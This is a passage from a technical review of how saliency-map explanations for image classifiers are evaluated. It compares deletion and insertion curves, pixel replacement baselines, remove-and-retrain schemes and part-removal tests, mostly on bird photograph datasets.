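With the same method and the same collection of bird photographs, the highest figure is 17 times the lowest for deletion area and 4.5 times for insertion area.

Scaling can't explain the gap between the insertion areas of 0.16 and 0.722. Probabilities never exceed 1, so dividing a curve by its highest value can't lower its area. Without this step, the 0.16 would have been the same or lower.

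The choice of photographs may explain a little of the difference. Chen and colleagues used 600 photographs that the classifier had identified correctly, three from each species. They also tested 400 misclassified photographs, measuring the probability of the correct species, and found insertion areas of only about 0.11 for Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. If 15% of a test set consisted of such photographs, an average of 0.72 would fall to roughly 0.63. But Gomez and colleagues measured the probability of the predicted species, which usually starts high whether or not the prediction is correct, so misclassified photographs should have lowered their average much less.

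Differences in the masking could matter more. Chen and colleagues ran their evaluation with a toolkit called Xplique, which may have used a different replacement for the masked pixels or a different step size. There is no standard for either. For example, *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) used 500 photographs and replaced 1.8% of the pixels at each step with a heavily blurred version, so even its deletion curve uses blur, while the ResNet50's uses black.

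The networks probably also differ in how much masking they can take before they misclassify the bird. If the ResNet50's deletion curve fell in a straight line to zero and stayed there, an area of 0.029 would mean that it reached zero with about 6% of the photograph black. If its insertion curve jumped from 0 to 1, an area of 0.16 would mean that the jump came when 84% of the photograph was sharp again. The same calculation for the ResNet-101 puts the jump at 28%. Real curves have less simple shapes, but the ResNet50 seems to stop identifying the species after a little damage to the photograph and to identify it again only when little damage is left.

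Chen and colleagues also ran the misclassified photographs through four networks, which shows the network's influence more clearly. The insertion area for Grad-CAM++ ranged from 0.109 to 0.161 across the networks, but it never differed from Score-CAM's by more than 0.016 on the same network. Switching networks therefore changed the score about three times as much as switching methods, although the photographs were not quite the same because each network made its own mistakes.

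The order of the methods carries over somewhat better than their scores. Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on both areas with the ResNet50 and the ConvNeXt-Base. Grad-CAM came last on insertion in both comparisons, but it had the highest insertion area of the six existing methods that Chen and colleagues tested on birds, just ahead of RISE at 0.719.

Shu's own method, Local Adjoint Correctors (LAC), shows how misleading a comparison across papers can be. It sends the last layer's activations backwards through the unchanged network, with small learned corrections at each stage, to produce an image for each feature map. The saliency map is the sum of these images, weighted by how strongly each feature map counts for or against the predicted species. The corrections learn to reconstruct the photograph, so they aren't trained on the masking scores.

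On the birds, LAC had a deletion area of 0.164 (lower is better) and an insertion area of 0.762 (higher is better). The best competing scores on the same network were 0.409 and 0.628, both from Grad-CAM++. LAC's deletion area was less than half of Grad-CAM++'s on that network, but ten times the 0.016 that Grad-CAM++ got with the ResNet50, so comparing methods across networks can mislead.

LAC's maps also overlapped the outline of the whole bird less than those of any competing method, with a mean overlap score of 0.319 compared with 0.576 for Score-CAM. Shu attributes this to the maps concentrating on edges and small distinctive parts, which fits a classifier that needs only part of the bird. This is another case where the more plausible map does worse on the masking curves.

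### Do 200 species push deletion areas towards zero?

A classifier that divided probability evenly among 200 species on a completely black photograph would give each species 0.005. A deletion curve on birds can therefore fall almost to zero, which it could not do in the three-class test on breast scans.

A classifier with many classes can still have a large deletion area. With the same 200 species, the ConvNeXt-Base's deletion areas were all above 0.4 except LAC's. Chen and colleagues also tested two collections of faces, with 8,631 and 10,177 people, and Grad-CAM's deletion areas there were 0.31 and 0.29, compared with 0.081 on birds. Their face classifiers also differ from their bird classifier in training and image size, so the comparison isn't clean, but the number of classes alone would predict smaller areas for faces, not larger ones. The number of classes mainly limits how low the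 curve can go, while how quickly it gets there depends on the classifier and the replacement.

A very small deletion area is a problem whatever its cause. If the class probability reaches its minimum once 6% of the photograph is removed, the order in which the other 94% is removed hardly affects the score, so the deletion area tests only the top few regions of the map. This may be why Finer-CAM and Grad-CAM both scored 0.024 on these birds, although they differed on a measure that also takes the most similar species into account.

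### Can a curve compare two classifiers?

In all these comparisons, the classifier should stay fixed while the maps vary. Kibria and Lafond instead used the curves to compare two ways of training a classifier.

Both classifiers are vision transformers of the same design, pretrained on ImageNet. The first, the classification encoder, learned to identify bird species. The second, the caption encoder, learned to produce output that a language model could use to describe each bird. Its training captions mention neither the species nor the background. Both encoders then received the same five rounds of training in identifying species and reached similar accuracies, 85.7% for the classification encoder and 84.7% for the caption encoder.

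Kibria and Lafond made maps in two ways. Attention rollout multiplies the network's attention weights through its layers and, for a given photograph, gives the same map whichever species it is meant to explain. The gradient-weighted version also uses the gradients of the target logit. They then replaced patches with the median colour of the training photographs, 5% at a time, and tracked the probability of the labelled species.

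| Measure | Map | Classification encoder | Caption encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most salient first (lower is better) | Gradient-weighted | 0.176 | 0.133 |
| Most salient first (lower is better) | Rollout | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| Least salient first (higher is better) | Gradient-weighted | 0.772 | 0.705 |
| Least salient first (higher is better) | Rollout | 0.782 | 0.714 |

The caption encoder's confidence drops sooner when masking starts with the most salient patches. Kibria and Lafond take this to mean that the encoder depends on a smaller set of meaningful regions, and that its maps reflect this dependence better. But its confidence also drops sooner when masking starts with the least salient patches, which is a worse result. A classifier that was more sensitive to masking in general would show both changes.

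In the worked example, suppose a second classifier relies on the same parts of the fulmar in the same order, but gives half the first classifier's probability once anything is missing. Its focus is no better and its map is exactly as good as the first one's, but the deletion area falls from 0.23 to 0.17, which looks like an improvement, and the negative-perturbation area falls from 0.58 to 0.34.

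The gap between the two areas narrowed slightly with gradient-weighted maps, from 0.595 to 0.572, and it narrowed from 0.662 to 0.624 with rollout. It also narrowed for both kinds of map on a larger transformer. The gap should have widened if the caption encoder's maps had only become better at separating important patches from unimportant ones.

The gap isn't decisive, because an area of 0.176 can't fall far. In relative terms, the area for salient patches fell by 25% and the area for unimportant patches by only 9%, so the focus reading remains possible. Kibria and Lafond repeated the experiment on photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, where the gap widened with captions, from 0.400 to 0.445 for gradient-weighted maps and from 0.473 to 0.494 for rollout. Better focus may well explain part of the result for pets, but general sensitivity explains the bird curves at least as well as better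 focus does.

A control that masks random patches could distinguish between the two readings by showing whether the caption encoder still loses confidence sooner than the other encoder. Kibria and Lafond do not report such a control. *endoExplain* (2026), a protocol for testing maps of colonoscopy classifiers, includes one in which random deletions cover exactly the same area as the deletions guided by the map.

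The caption encoder's curves might also be lower for less interesting reasons. The classification encoder was trained to name species for ten rounds in total and the caption encoder for five, so the difference could come from the amount of this training rather than the captions. The caption encoder's class probabilities may also have been lower before any masking. Kibria and Lafond divide the plotted curves by the starting probability, which would correct for this, but their definition of the areas doesn't mention the division.

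### How strong is the statistical evidence?

Kibria and Lafond compare the encoders on 8,646 pairs of scores and report p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁶ for the deletion areas. Each of the 2,882 test photographs contributes three pairs, because Kibria and Lafond trained each kind of encoder from three random seeds. The three pairs from one photograph are unlikely to be independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the 8,646 pairs used in the test.

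The small number of networks is a more serious limit. A claim about the effect of caption training is about encoders in general, so the sample is only three encoders of each kind, however many photographs are used. Even if the caption encoder did better in all three pairs, a result that one-sided, in either direction, would occur by chance a quarter of the time. The larger transformer and the pet photographs show differences in the same directions, which makes a real difference between the encoders fairly likely, but the tiny p-values add little evidence for it.

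The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. With gradient-weighted maps, the caption encoder's advantage on salient patches has an effect size of 0.39, and the classification encoder's advantage on unimportant patches has an effect size of 0.41. The two advantages are about equal by this measure, although the abstract describes the classification encoder as only "slightly more robust" when low-scoring regions are removed. That description fits the pet experiment better, where the corresponding effect sizes are 0.44 and 0.12.

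### Background and body points

Kibria and Lafond also compared the maps with the dataset's annotations, using three measures. The background fraction is the share of a map's total score that falls outside the bird's outline. The body-point ratio is the average score in small circles around the annotated points, such as the beak and the tail, divided by the average score on the rest of the bird. Earth mover's distance is roughly how far the map's scores would have to move to match a map of blobs centred on those points.

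| Measure | Map | Classification encoder | Caption encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background fraction | Gradient-weighted | 0.685 | 0.614 |
| Background fraction | Rollout | 0.612 | 0.564 |
| Body-point ratio | Gradient-weighted | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Body-point ratio | Rollout | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Earth mover's distance | Gradient-weighted | 0.148 | 0.144 |
| Earth mover's distance | Rollout | 0.142 | 0.133 |

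All the changes favour the caption encoder, though several are small. They don't depend on how the classifier reacts to masking, so they give some independent support to the interpretation that the caption encoder focuses more on the animal. Captions about the bird alone could plausibly draw a network's attention to the bird, but they can't be the whole explanation. The background fraction also fell for the pets, from 0.528 to 0.479 with gradient-weighted maps, even though their captions described the surrounding scene as well.

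But these numbers measure only how plausible the maps are. For the classification encoder, switching from gradient-weighted maps to rollout lowers the background fraction by 0.073. Keeping gradient-weighted maps and switching to the caption encoder lowers it by about as much (0.071). The first switch doesn't change the network, so a difference of this size can come entirely from the mapping method.

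*Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) examined two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and found a far larger effect of this kind. Prototype networks classify a photograph by comparing parts of it with stored parts of training photographs, called prototypes, and they show the user the matching patches. These two networks locate the patches by enlarging a coarse grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph. With ProtoTree, 51.9% of the patches on test photographs lay almost entirely on the background, which suggests that the classifier relies heavily on branches and sky. When the experimenters traced the same scores back to the pixels with a method called prototype relevance propagation, the figure fell to 0.5%.

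Xu-Darme and colleagues used a short deletion curve to decide which patches to trust. They blackened at most 2% of the pixels, to keep the altered photographs close to normal ones, and measured how much of the similarity to the prototype remained. For ProtoTree's test patches, an average of 95% remained when the built-in method chose the pixels, 65% with relevance propagation and 98% with a random map. The built-in patches were therefore barely better than random, and the network's apparent reliance on background came mostly from the way it displayed the patches.

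Gomez and colleagues plotted deletion and insertion curves for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, using the networks' own maps. The deletion areas, where lower is better, were 0.296 for ProtoPNet and 0.212 for ProtoTree, roughly ten times those of the ResNet50. Yet their insertion areas of 0.37 and 0.43 were better than any the ResNet50 achieved. Imprecise maps could explain the poor deletion areas, and classifiers that tolerate masking well could explain both results. We can't determine how much each contributes from these areas, because both depend on the classifier and the map together.

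### Cropped birds

The methods were much harder to tell apart on the ProtoPNet photographs, which were cropped to the box around the bird. With a ResNet50 inside ProtoPNet, the average similarity left after masking was 71% for the built-in method, 61% for relevance propagation and 93% for a random map. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest this is because the bird fills more of a cropped photograph, so even an imprecise map is unlikely to miss it.

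The cropped and uncropped results come from different designs, so the crop may not be the only cause. ProtoPNet's results on car photographs, which seem to have been left uncropped, provide a partial check. On the cars, the built-in method left 88% of the similarity and relevance propagation left 68%, twice the difference found on the cropped birds. That fits their explanation, though cars and birds differ in many other ways.

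Cropping also made the background problem less visible. On the cropped birds, 8.8% of the built-in patches and 8.0% of those from relevance propagation lay almost entirely on background. Tests on these photographs alone would have given little reason to suspect the built-in method, even though it put half of its patches in the wrong place on ProtoTree's uncropped photographs.

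## How much does the score depend on what replaces the removed pixels?

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so an experimenter who removes a fulmar's bill from a photograph has to put something in its place, such as a grey patch. If the probability of fulmar then falls, the classifier may have lost evidence it was using, but it may also be reacting to the patch, which is unlike anything in its training images. The test measures only the total fall, so it can't show how much each effect contributed.

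In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A ResNet50 that had classified 76.7% of the intact photographs correctly got only 0.5% of the altered ones right. But new networks of the same design, trained on photographs altered in this way, reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information about the class, but the original network could not use it. The new networks may have relied on different evidence from the original, so we don't know how much of the original's own evidence survived. Still, the fall to 0.5% clearly overstates how much information the missing pixels held.

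### How unusual are the altered birds?

Gomez and colleagues looked for signs of this problem on CUB-200-2011. They compared a ResNet50's internal representations of 100 photographs, at various stages of deletion and insertion, with its representations of 500 unaltered test photographs. They plotted the representations using UMAP, which reduces them to two dimensions while trying to keep similar ones together.

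When 40% of a photograph was black, its point was already far from the cloud of normal photographs. As the black area grew, the points converged on a single spot, because every photograph ends up entirely black. The points for blurred photographs also moved away from the cloud, but less far. Gomez and colleagues think this is because a blurred photograph keeps its coarse structure. They also suggest that classifiers are designed for images that contain an object, so removing the object may be enough to make an image abnormal for them.

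The UMAP plot shows that the network represents these photographs differently, but not how erratic its response is, because distances between groups in such a plot are only a rough guide. The 40% mark is also late for this network, which seems to stop identifying the species once a few per cent of the photograph is black. For the deletion score, it matters more whether a photograph with a few small black squares is already unusual.

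### Rankings that change with the replacement

Strange images would do little harm to comparisons between maps if they affected every map equally. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Back to the Baseline*. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the calculation with 11 different replacements: black, a random colour, the mean or median colour of the dataset, the mean colour of the photograph, two kinds of noise, two ways of shuffling pixels, and two ways of scrambling the photograph's spatial frequencies.

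The ranking of the methods by deletion area changed a lot depending on what replaced the removed pixels, including on a vision transformer. An experimenter could therefore make a favoured method look better by choosing the replacement.

On the ResNet50, the ranking by insertion area was much more stable than the ranking by deletion area. On the transformer, the insertion ranking depended much more on the replacement and was only slightly more stable than the deletion ranking. Picard and colleagues argue against preferring insertion, even though the ResNet50 result seems to favor it. They measured how unusual each altered image was by the distance between the network's representation of it and that of the nearest training photograph. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out of distribution by this measure. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still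 fairly normal.

Their explanation is that an insertion curve starts from an image very unlike those the classifier was trained on, and the best-scoring map is the one that makes the image resemble them again in the fewest steps. This could favour the same maps whatever replaces the removed pixels, even if those maps aren't the most faithful.

The figure for deletion is less reassuring than it sounds, because the replacement pixels could still affect the score. Suppose the class probability stays at 0.80 until a tenth of the photograph has been removed, then drops to zero. The whole area under the curve comes from that first tenth, when the photograph looks nearly normal, but its size depends on when the drop comes, and a strange-looking patch could have caused the drop. Picard and colleagues conclude only that deletion could be reliable if the replacement removed information precisely enough.

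Picard and colleagues wanted a replacement that removes information, which they measured by how far the logits fall, and that also keeps the image close to the training photographs. None of their 11 replacements did both well, and those that lowered the logits more left the image less like the training photographs. With several of them, the ResNet50 often predicted some class with high confidence even when the replacement filled the entire image. An insertion curve that starts from such an image starts with evidence for the wrong class.

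Picard and colleagues tested 12 methods with 10 replacements and found that the ranking still depended on the replacement when the score was the insertion area minus the deletion area. Other researchers had proposed this difference as a more consistent score, and found it so with fewer methods and replacements. Ra-NEM came first on three of four classifiers by this difference. Its evaluation used zeros for deletion and blur for insertion, which *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* calls the standard.

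The order in which regions are removed can affect a score's reliability more than what replaces them. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) rates the reliability of a masking score called IROF on satellite images. When the most relevant regions were removed first, reliability was 0.64 with the mean colour, 0.61 with black and 0.58 with uniform noise. Removing the least relevant regions first, still with the mean colour, raised it to 0.75.

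### Two best orders for one linear model

The disagreement doesn't require a complicated network. In a linear model, the output is the sum of each input $x_i$ times its weight $w_i$, plus a constant. Replacing $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

so the effect depends on the replacement as well as on the model and the input.

If two inputs are −0.1 and −1 and their weights are −3 and −1, the output is 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, leaving out the constant. (Pixel values can be negative because experimenters usually rescale them before giving them to the network.) The two changes to compare are setting an input to zero and adding random noise that averages 0.5.

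| | Weight | Input | Fall after zeroing | Average fall after adding noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | −3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Second input | −1 | −1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The best deletion score comes from removing the input with the largest effect first. That is the second input when removed inputs are replaced with zeros, and the first input when they are replaced with noise. So for the same model and inputs, the map that scores best with one replacement scores worst with the other.

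Picard and colleagues prove a general version. When the removed inputs are set to zero, the best maps for a linear model rank the inputs by $w_i x_i$, as Gradient × Input and RISE do. When noise is added instead, they conclude that the best maps rank the inputs by $w_i$ alone, as plain gradients do.

The second proof has the removal order backwards. It removes the input with the highest weight first, so in the example −1 goes before −3 and the output falls from 1.3 to 0.8 to −0.7. Removing the input with weight −3 first gives a smaller area, because the output falls from 1.3 to −0.2 to −0.7. When the noise has a positive average, the input with the most negative weight should be removed first, so a plain gradient map gives the worst order unless someone flips its signs. The main point still holds, because the best order depends on the weights alone with noise and on weights times inputs with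 zeroing.

The proof also adds noise to the pixel, while the experiments overwrite it with noise. Overwriting with noise that averages 0.5 would lower the output by 1.8 for the first input and 1.5 for the second, so the first input should still be removed first.

The formula compares the photograph with a particular altered version, so the score depends on the replacement. A groove-billed ani is a black bird, so painting its wing black changes the pixels very little, even if the classifier relies heavily on the wing's colour. Painting the wing white changes them a lot. If the class probability fell slightly with black and sharply with white, both results would be correct, because they measure the effects of different changes to the wing.

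### Breast scans and masking inside the network

With a transformer, an experimenter can remove part of an image without replacing its pixels. The network passes information between image patches through a mechanism called attention, and blocking a patch in that calculation keeps its information from reaching the rest of the network.

Poolpol and colleagues compared this attention masking with three ordinary replacements on their three-class breast MRI classifier. The next table gives the deletion areas, where lower is better. HiResCAM is essentially the same method as Linear Approximation in the bird tests. The methods other than HiResCAM and Grad-CAM combine attention weights with gradients in different ways.

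| Method | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When black replaces the removed pixels, the scores are near random. With attention masking, every method is clearly better than random, and two are clearly better than the rest. Poolpol and colleagues think black fails because it produces images unlike anything in the training data, and they recommend attention masking.

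Their black is extreme, however. They rescaled the scans to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then set black to −10 and white to 10, both outside the range of any test scan. Replacing patches with the darkest value in the same scan also separates the real methods from the random order. Grad-CAM then leads the random order by 0.153, not much less than its lead of 0.176 with attention masking. So the result is evidence against using a black that no scan contains, and much weaker evidence against painting over patches in general. White is equally extreme but still partly separates the methods, which suggests that being out of range isn't the whole explanation.

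The rankings in this table hardly depend on how the experimenter removes the patches, although the paper's abstract says they depend on it strongly. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the first two places in every column, and HiResCAM is always last. The top two swap places once, but the differences between them are well within the margins of error. The removal method does change how far the scores are from chance. Picard and colleagues found much less stable rankings, but they compared more than twice as many methods, including several that behave very differently from one another.

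A second table in the paper lists 0.445 and 0.447 for GMAR's two variants under the same attention masking, instead of 0.412. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The figures for the other methods match in both tables. With the second table's figures, GMAR drops to last place, though it stays below the random order's 0.512.

In the same study, Poolpol and colleagues also tested how much the methods gain from explaining a particular class. They made each gradient method class-agnostic by averaging its maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that support for one class would not cancel evidence against another. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, and Gradient Attention Rollout's from 0.336 to 0.409. The other methods changed by less than 0.01. Last-layer attention and attention rollout, which are already class-agnostic, scored 0.407 and 0.413, about the same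 as most of the averaged maps.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the best methods owe some of their advantage to information about the class rather than to a better way of tracing importance. That seems right for the two leaders, although the switch to absolute gradients may account for some of their loss. It also means that comparing a class-specific method with a class-agnostic one partly measures the effect of class information.

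Saliency maps that use class information can lose their advantage on birds. For both of Kibria and Lafond's encoders, class-agnostic rollout had a better area under the deletion curve than the gradient-weighted version. This may be because the curve falls whenever the bird is removed, whichever species the map explains.

Attention masking can't be used on the VGG-16 in the two-species test, because a convolutional network has no attention between patches to block. Even for transformers, it may not fully solve the problem, since a network trained with every patch present is then tested with some missing.

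### Why do the two-species scores agree?

The choice of replacement seems to have little effect on the two-species test. In Eriksson and colleagues' re-run, keeping the positive regions of the leader's contrastive Grad-CAM map gave the leader a share of 0.858 with blur, 0.850 with zeros and 0.857 with the mean colour. The scores for Linear Approximation vary a little more. The largest change is in the runner-up's share when the negative regions of the contrastive map are kept, from 0.211 with blur to 0.253 with zeros.

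The re-run compared contrastive maps with ordinary ones using three map-making methods, four scores and three replacements. The contrastive map scored better in all 36 comparisons. On each score, the three contrastive methods also ranked in the same order with all three replacements. So the main result doesn't depend on which of these three replacements is used.

Part of the reason is that the differences are large. A shift of 0.03 can reorder 15 methods whose scores lie close together, as in the experiments of Picard and colleagues, but it can't reverse a gap of 0.30 between a contrastive and an ordinary map. The three replacements are also fairly similar, since all of them leave a smooth or flat area and none adds noise or shuffles pixels. Picard and colleagues did not test blur, so their results and these overlap only on black and the mean colour.

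The agreement doesn't show that the classifier responded normally to the altered photographs. All three replacements can bias its output in the same direction, for example by leaving the same outline around the regions that remain. The relative probability can also hide a difference between two replacements, because it doesn't change when both species' logits fall by the same amount. Suppose the logits are 7 for fulmar, 5 for albatross and 0 for each of the other 198 species. Blur lowers both seabird logits by 1, and black lowers both by 4. The fulmar's relative probability is 0.88 in each case, but its class probability falls from 0.76 to 0.61 with blur and to 0.09 with black.

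That is partly a strength when the question is about two species, because damage that lowers the classifier's confidence in every class shouldn't count for or against the map. But it also means similar shares are weak evidence of similar behaviour. The shares are also averages, and the results for individual photographs could move in opposite directions. Publishing the two class probabilities next to the share would resolve the first problem and take almost no extra work.

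### Retraining on the altered photographs

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Training the classifier on photographs with the same kind of patches should keep the patches themselves from distorting its predictions. The experimenter makes a saliency map for every training and test photograph, replaces the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, and trains new networks from scratch. If the maps are good, the new networks' accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced.

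The first test of retraining used artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of which carried information. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless inputs first, so accuracy should not drop until all 12 are removed. Accuracy stayed level until exactly that point with retraining, but fell early without it, which made the worst ranking look like a good one.

The main experiments used ImageNet, Birdsnap (another collection of bird photographs) and a collection of food photographs. Plain gradients, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one) did no better than a random choice of pixels and usually did worse, although they had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from 15 noisy copies of each photograph, did far better than random on all three collections.

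The cost is high. The experiments needed 540 altered datasets, and Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each, which makes 2,700 training runs.

The conceptual problem may be more serious, since the network being tested isn't the one the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognises fulmars by the bill, and an accurate map marks the bill. If the experimenter covers the bill in every photograph, a network retrained on those photographs can learn to recognise fulmars by the tail. Its accuracy stays high, so the accurate map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both points. They argue that a sharp fall in accuracy still suggests the removed pixels mattered to the original network, and that testing several levels of removal should reveal redundant features once the last of them is removed.

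ROAR seems to measure where the photographs contain information about the species, which is related to what the classifier used but isn't the same. A map that mostly outlines the bird could therefore do well on ROAR without revealing much about the classifier. The best maps on Birdsnap were the combined versions of Guided Backprop, which fits this worry because that method's maps for an X-ray hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights.

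### Filling the gap from its neighbours

Retraining also introduces a new source of error, because the new network can learn to identify a bird from the shape of the removed area. If a map marks a heron precisely and the experimenter paints the marked pixels grey, the heron's outline is still visible in the photograph.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. A network trained only on the masks from one method, with no pixel values from the photographs, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. An accurate map can therefore do badly on ROAR, because the mask itself can keep accuracy high after the removal, regardless of which pixels are left.

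The ROAD method makes removed pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four neighbours that share a side with the pixel each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, the calculation becomes a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. ROAD then adds a little random noise to hide the regularity of the replacement values.

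Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. When they replaced the removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the classifier, the two rankings were essentially uncorrelated (−0.01). With interpolation, the correlation was 0.61. Interpolation also made retraining nearly unnecessary. The correlation between the rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

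A correlation of 0.61 still leaves a good deal of disagreement. Rong and colleagues think some of it may be legitimate, since a map can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. Agreement between two versions of a test also doesn't prove that either is right.

The method probably works best when the missing pixels are scattered. If the pixels removed using a Grad-CAM map cover a bird's whole head, the interpolation can use only the pixels around the edge of the hole, so it produces a smooth smear much like a heavy blur. Repeating the two-species test with this replacement would take little work, but the two teams used only blur, zeros and the mean colour.

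Smooth maps may have an unfair advantage in these tests. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) examined ROAR on three datasets, including CUB-200. Smoothing a finished map can't add information about the classifier, yet one kind of smoothing seems to have improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons, and another in 76 of 81. This is probably because smoothed maps remove pixels in large patches, leaving fewer neighbouring pixels to reveal what is missing than scattered gaps do. The same effect may also have helped SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues found tended to remove whole objects.

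### Generated fill-ins and replacements made for one network

A generative model could fill the hole with something realistic, such as more sky where the bird used to be, but Picard and colleagues point out that the model may restore the evidence that was removed. Their example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them, so an accurate saliency map ranks the snow as most important. When the experimenter removes the snow, the generative model uses the rest of the scene to fill the gap with snow again. The classifier's output hardly changes, and the accurate map gets a bad score. If the experimenter removes the dog instead, the model may fill the space with snow and add to the evidence for a husky.

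The same thing would happen to the albatross classifier that relies on open sea. The generative model could also give a bird another species' bill, and the probability would then change because of a feature that was not in the photograph. Picard and colleagues show another problem using two very different masks, one scattered at random and one more structured. The generative model reconstructed nearly the same picture from both, so the two maps would get similar deletion scores.

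They propose making a separate replacement image for each network. They start from an image with the dataset's typical mix of coarse and fine detail and adjust it until the network's last layer receives only zeros. The output then depends only on the constants in that layer, so the image as a whole contains no features that the network uses. On the ResNet50, this replacement removed information more efficiently than existing replacements while staying closer to the training photographs.

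The way closeness is measured partly guarantees that the image will be close to the training photographs. Picard and colleagues measure closeness using the same internal activations that they set to zero, and they note that the distance from an image with zero activations to the nearest training photograph can't exceed the size of that photograph's activations. The image is also neutral only when it fills the whole frame. If a piece of the image is pasted over a bird's head, it has edges and a new context, and the network might detect features there.

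The replacement images made for nine networks look very different from one another, so experimenters would have to make a new one for every classifier. The search for a replacement image is not guaranteed to find the best one. If two bird classifiers need different replacements, a difference between their deletion curves could come from the replacements, the classifiers or the maps.

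## Does removing whole body parts give a fairer test?

If a computer draws the bird, it can also draw the same bird without a beak. This leaves no hole to fill with blur or grey, and a classifier can learn during training what a beakless bird looks like. Hesse and colleagues built the FunnyBirds collection to test explanations this way. Other researchers have since tried something similar with photographs, by painting out parts or whole animals.

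### Birds with removable parts

Hesse and colleagues designed 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, and picked the 50 species at random from the possible combinations. For each image, the renderer adds the species' five parts to a neutral body, then varies the viewpoint and lighting and scatters objects in the background. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

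Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never turns it into a different species, but it can leave more than one species possible. In half of the training images, Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five parts at random, then labelled each image with every species that has all the remaining parts. If only the tail is left and six species share that tail, the classifier should give each a probability of 1/6. The classifier has therefore already been trained on birds without wings when one appears in the test.

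Unlike retraining with ROAR, training on birds with missing parts requires only one classifier for all the saliency methods, and the missing parts don't depend on any map. However, the test can't be used on an existing bird classifier. Training on incomplete birds probably also changes what the classifier learns, because it has to learn to use whichever parts are left.

### Scoring a map part by part

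The single-deletion score compares the map with the effect of removing each part.

1. Run the classifier on the whole bird and note the logit of the target species.
2. Render the bird without its beak, run the classifier again and record how far that logit falls. Do the same for the other four parts.
3. Add up the map's scores over the pixels of each part, including a narrow margin for its edges.
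4. Compute the rank correlation between the five sums and the five falls.

With $\rho_n$ as the rank correlation for image $n$, the score over $N$ images is

$$SD = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

A map that always ranks the parts correctly scores 1, and random maps score about 0.5. The next table gives invented values for one bird.

| Part | Fall in logit | Pixels | Average map score | Sum of map scores |
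|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 3.0 | 100 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Wings | 2.0 | 900 | 0.05 | 45 |
| Tail | 1.5 | 400 | 0.04 | 16 |
| Eyes | 0.6 | 50 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Feet | 0.2 | 100 | 0.08 | 8 |

For five parts without ties, the rank correlation is 1 minus one twentieth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. Ranking the parts by their sums puts the wings ahead of the beak and the feet ahead of the eyes, so four parts are each one place off. That gives a correlation of 1 − 4/20 = 0.8 and a score of 0.90. Each swap lowers the score by the same amount, although the beak and wings matter far more to this classifier than the eyes and feet do.

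If we averaged the pixel scores in each part instead of adding them up, the order would be beak, eyes, feet, wings, tail. The correlation would drop to 0.2 and the score to 0.60, for the same map and the same classifier. Summing makes sense if the pixel scores are contributions that add up, since removing a wing removes all of its pixels. But a person looking at the heat map would see the beak as the brightest part and might well think it was the most important. Hesse and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct way to turn an explanation into part scores.

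### How true is the "true" importance?

The drops in the logit serve as the ground truth, but they are also estimates, because removing one part at a time can miss the effects of parts that substitute for each other or work together. We can roughly estimate how often the remaining parts are enough to identify the species from the number of versions of each part. After a bird loses its tail, it could belong to another species only if that species shares its other four parts. With 50 species chosen at random, each bird has on average about 0.15 such species. For the other parts, the average is between 0.04 and 0.10.

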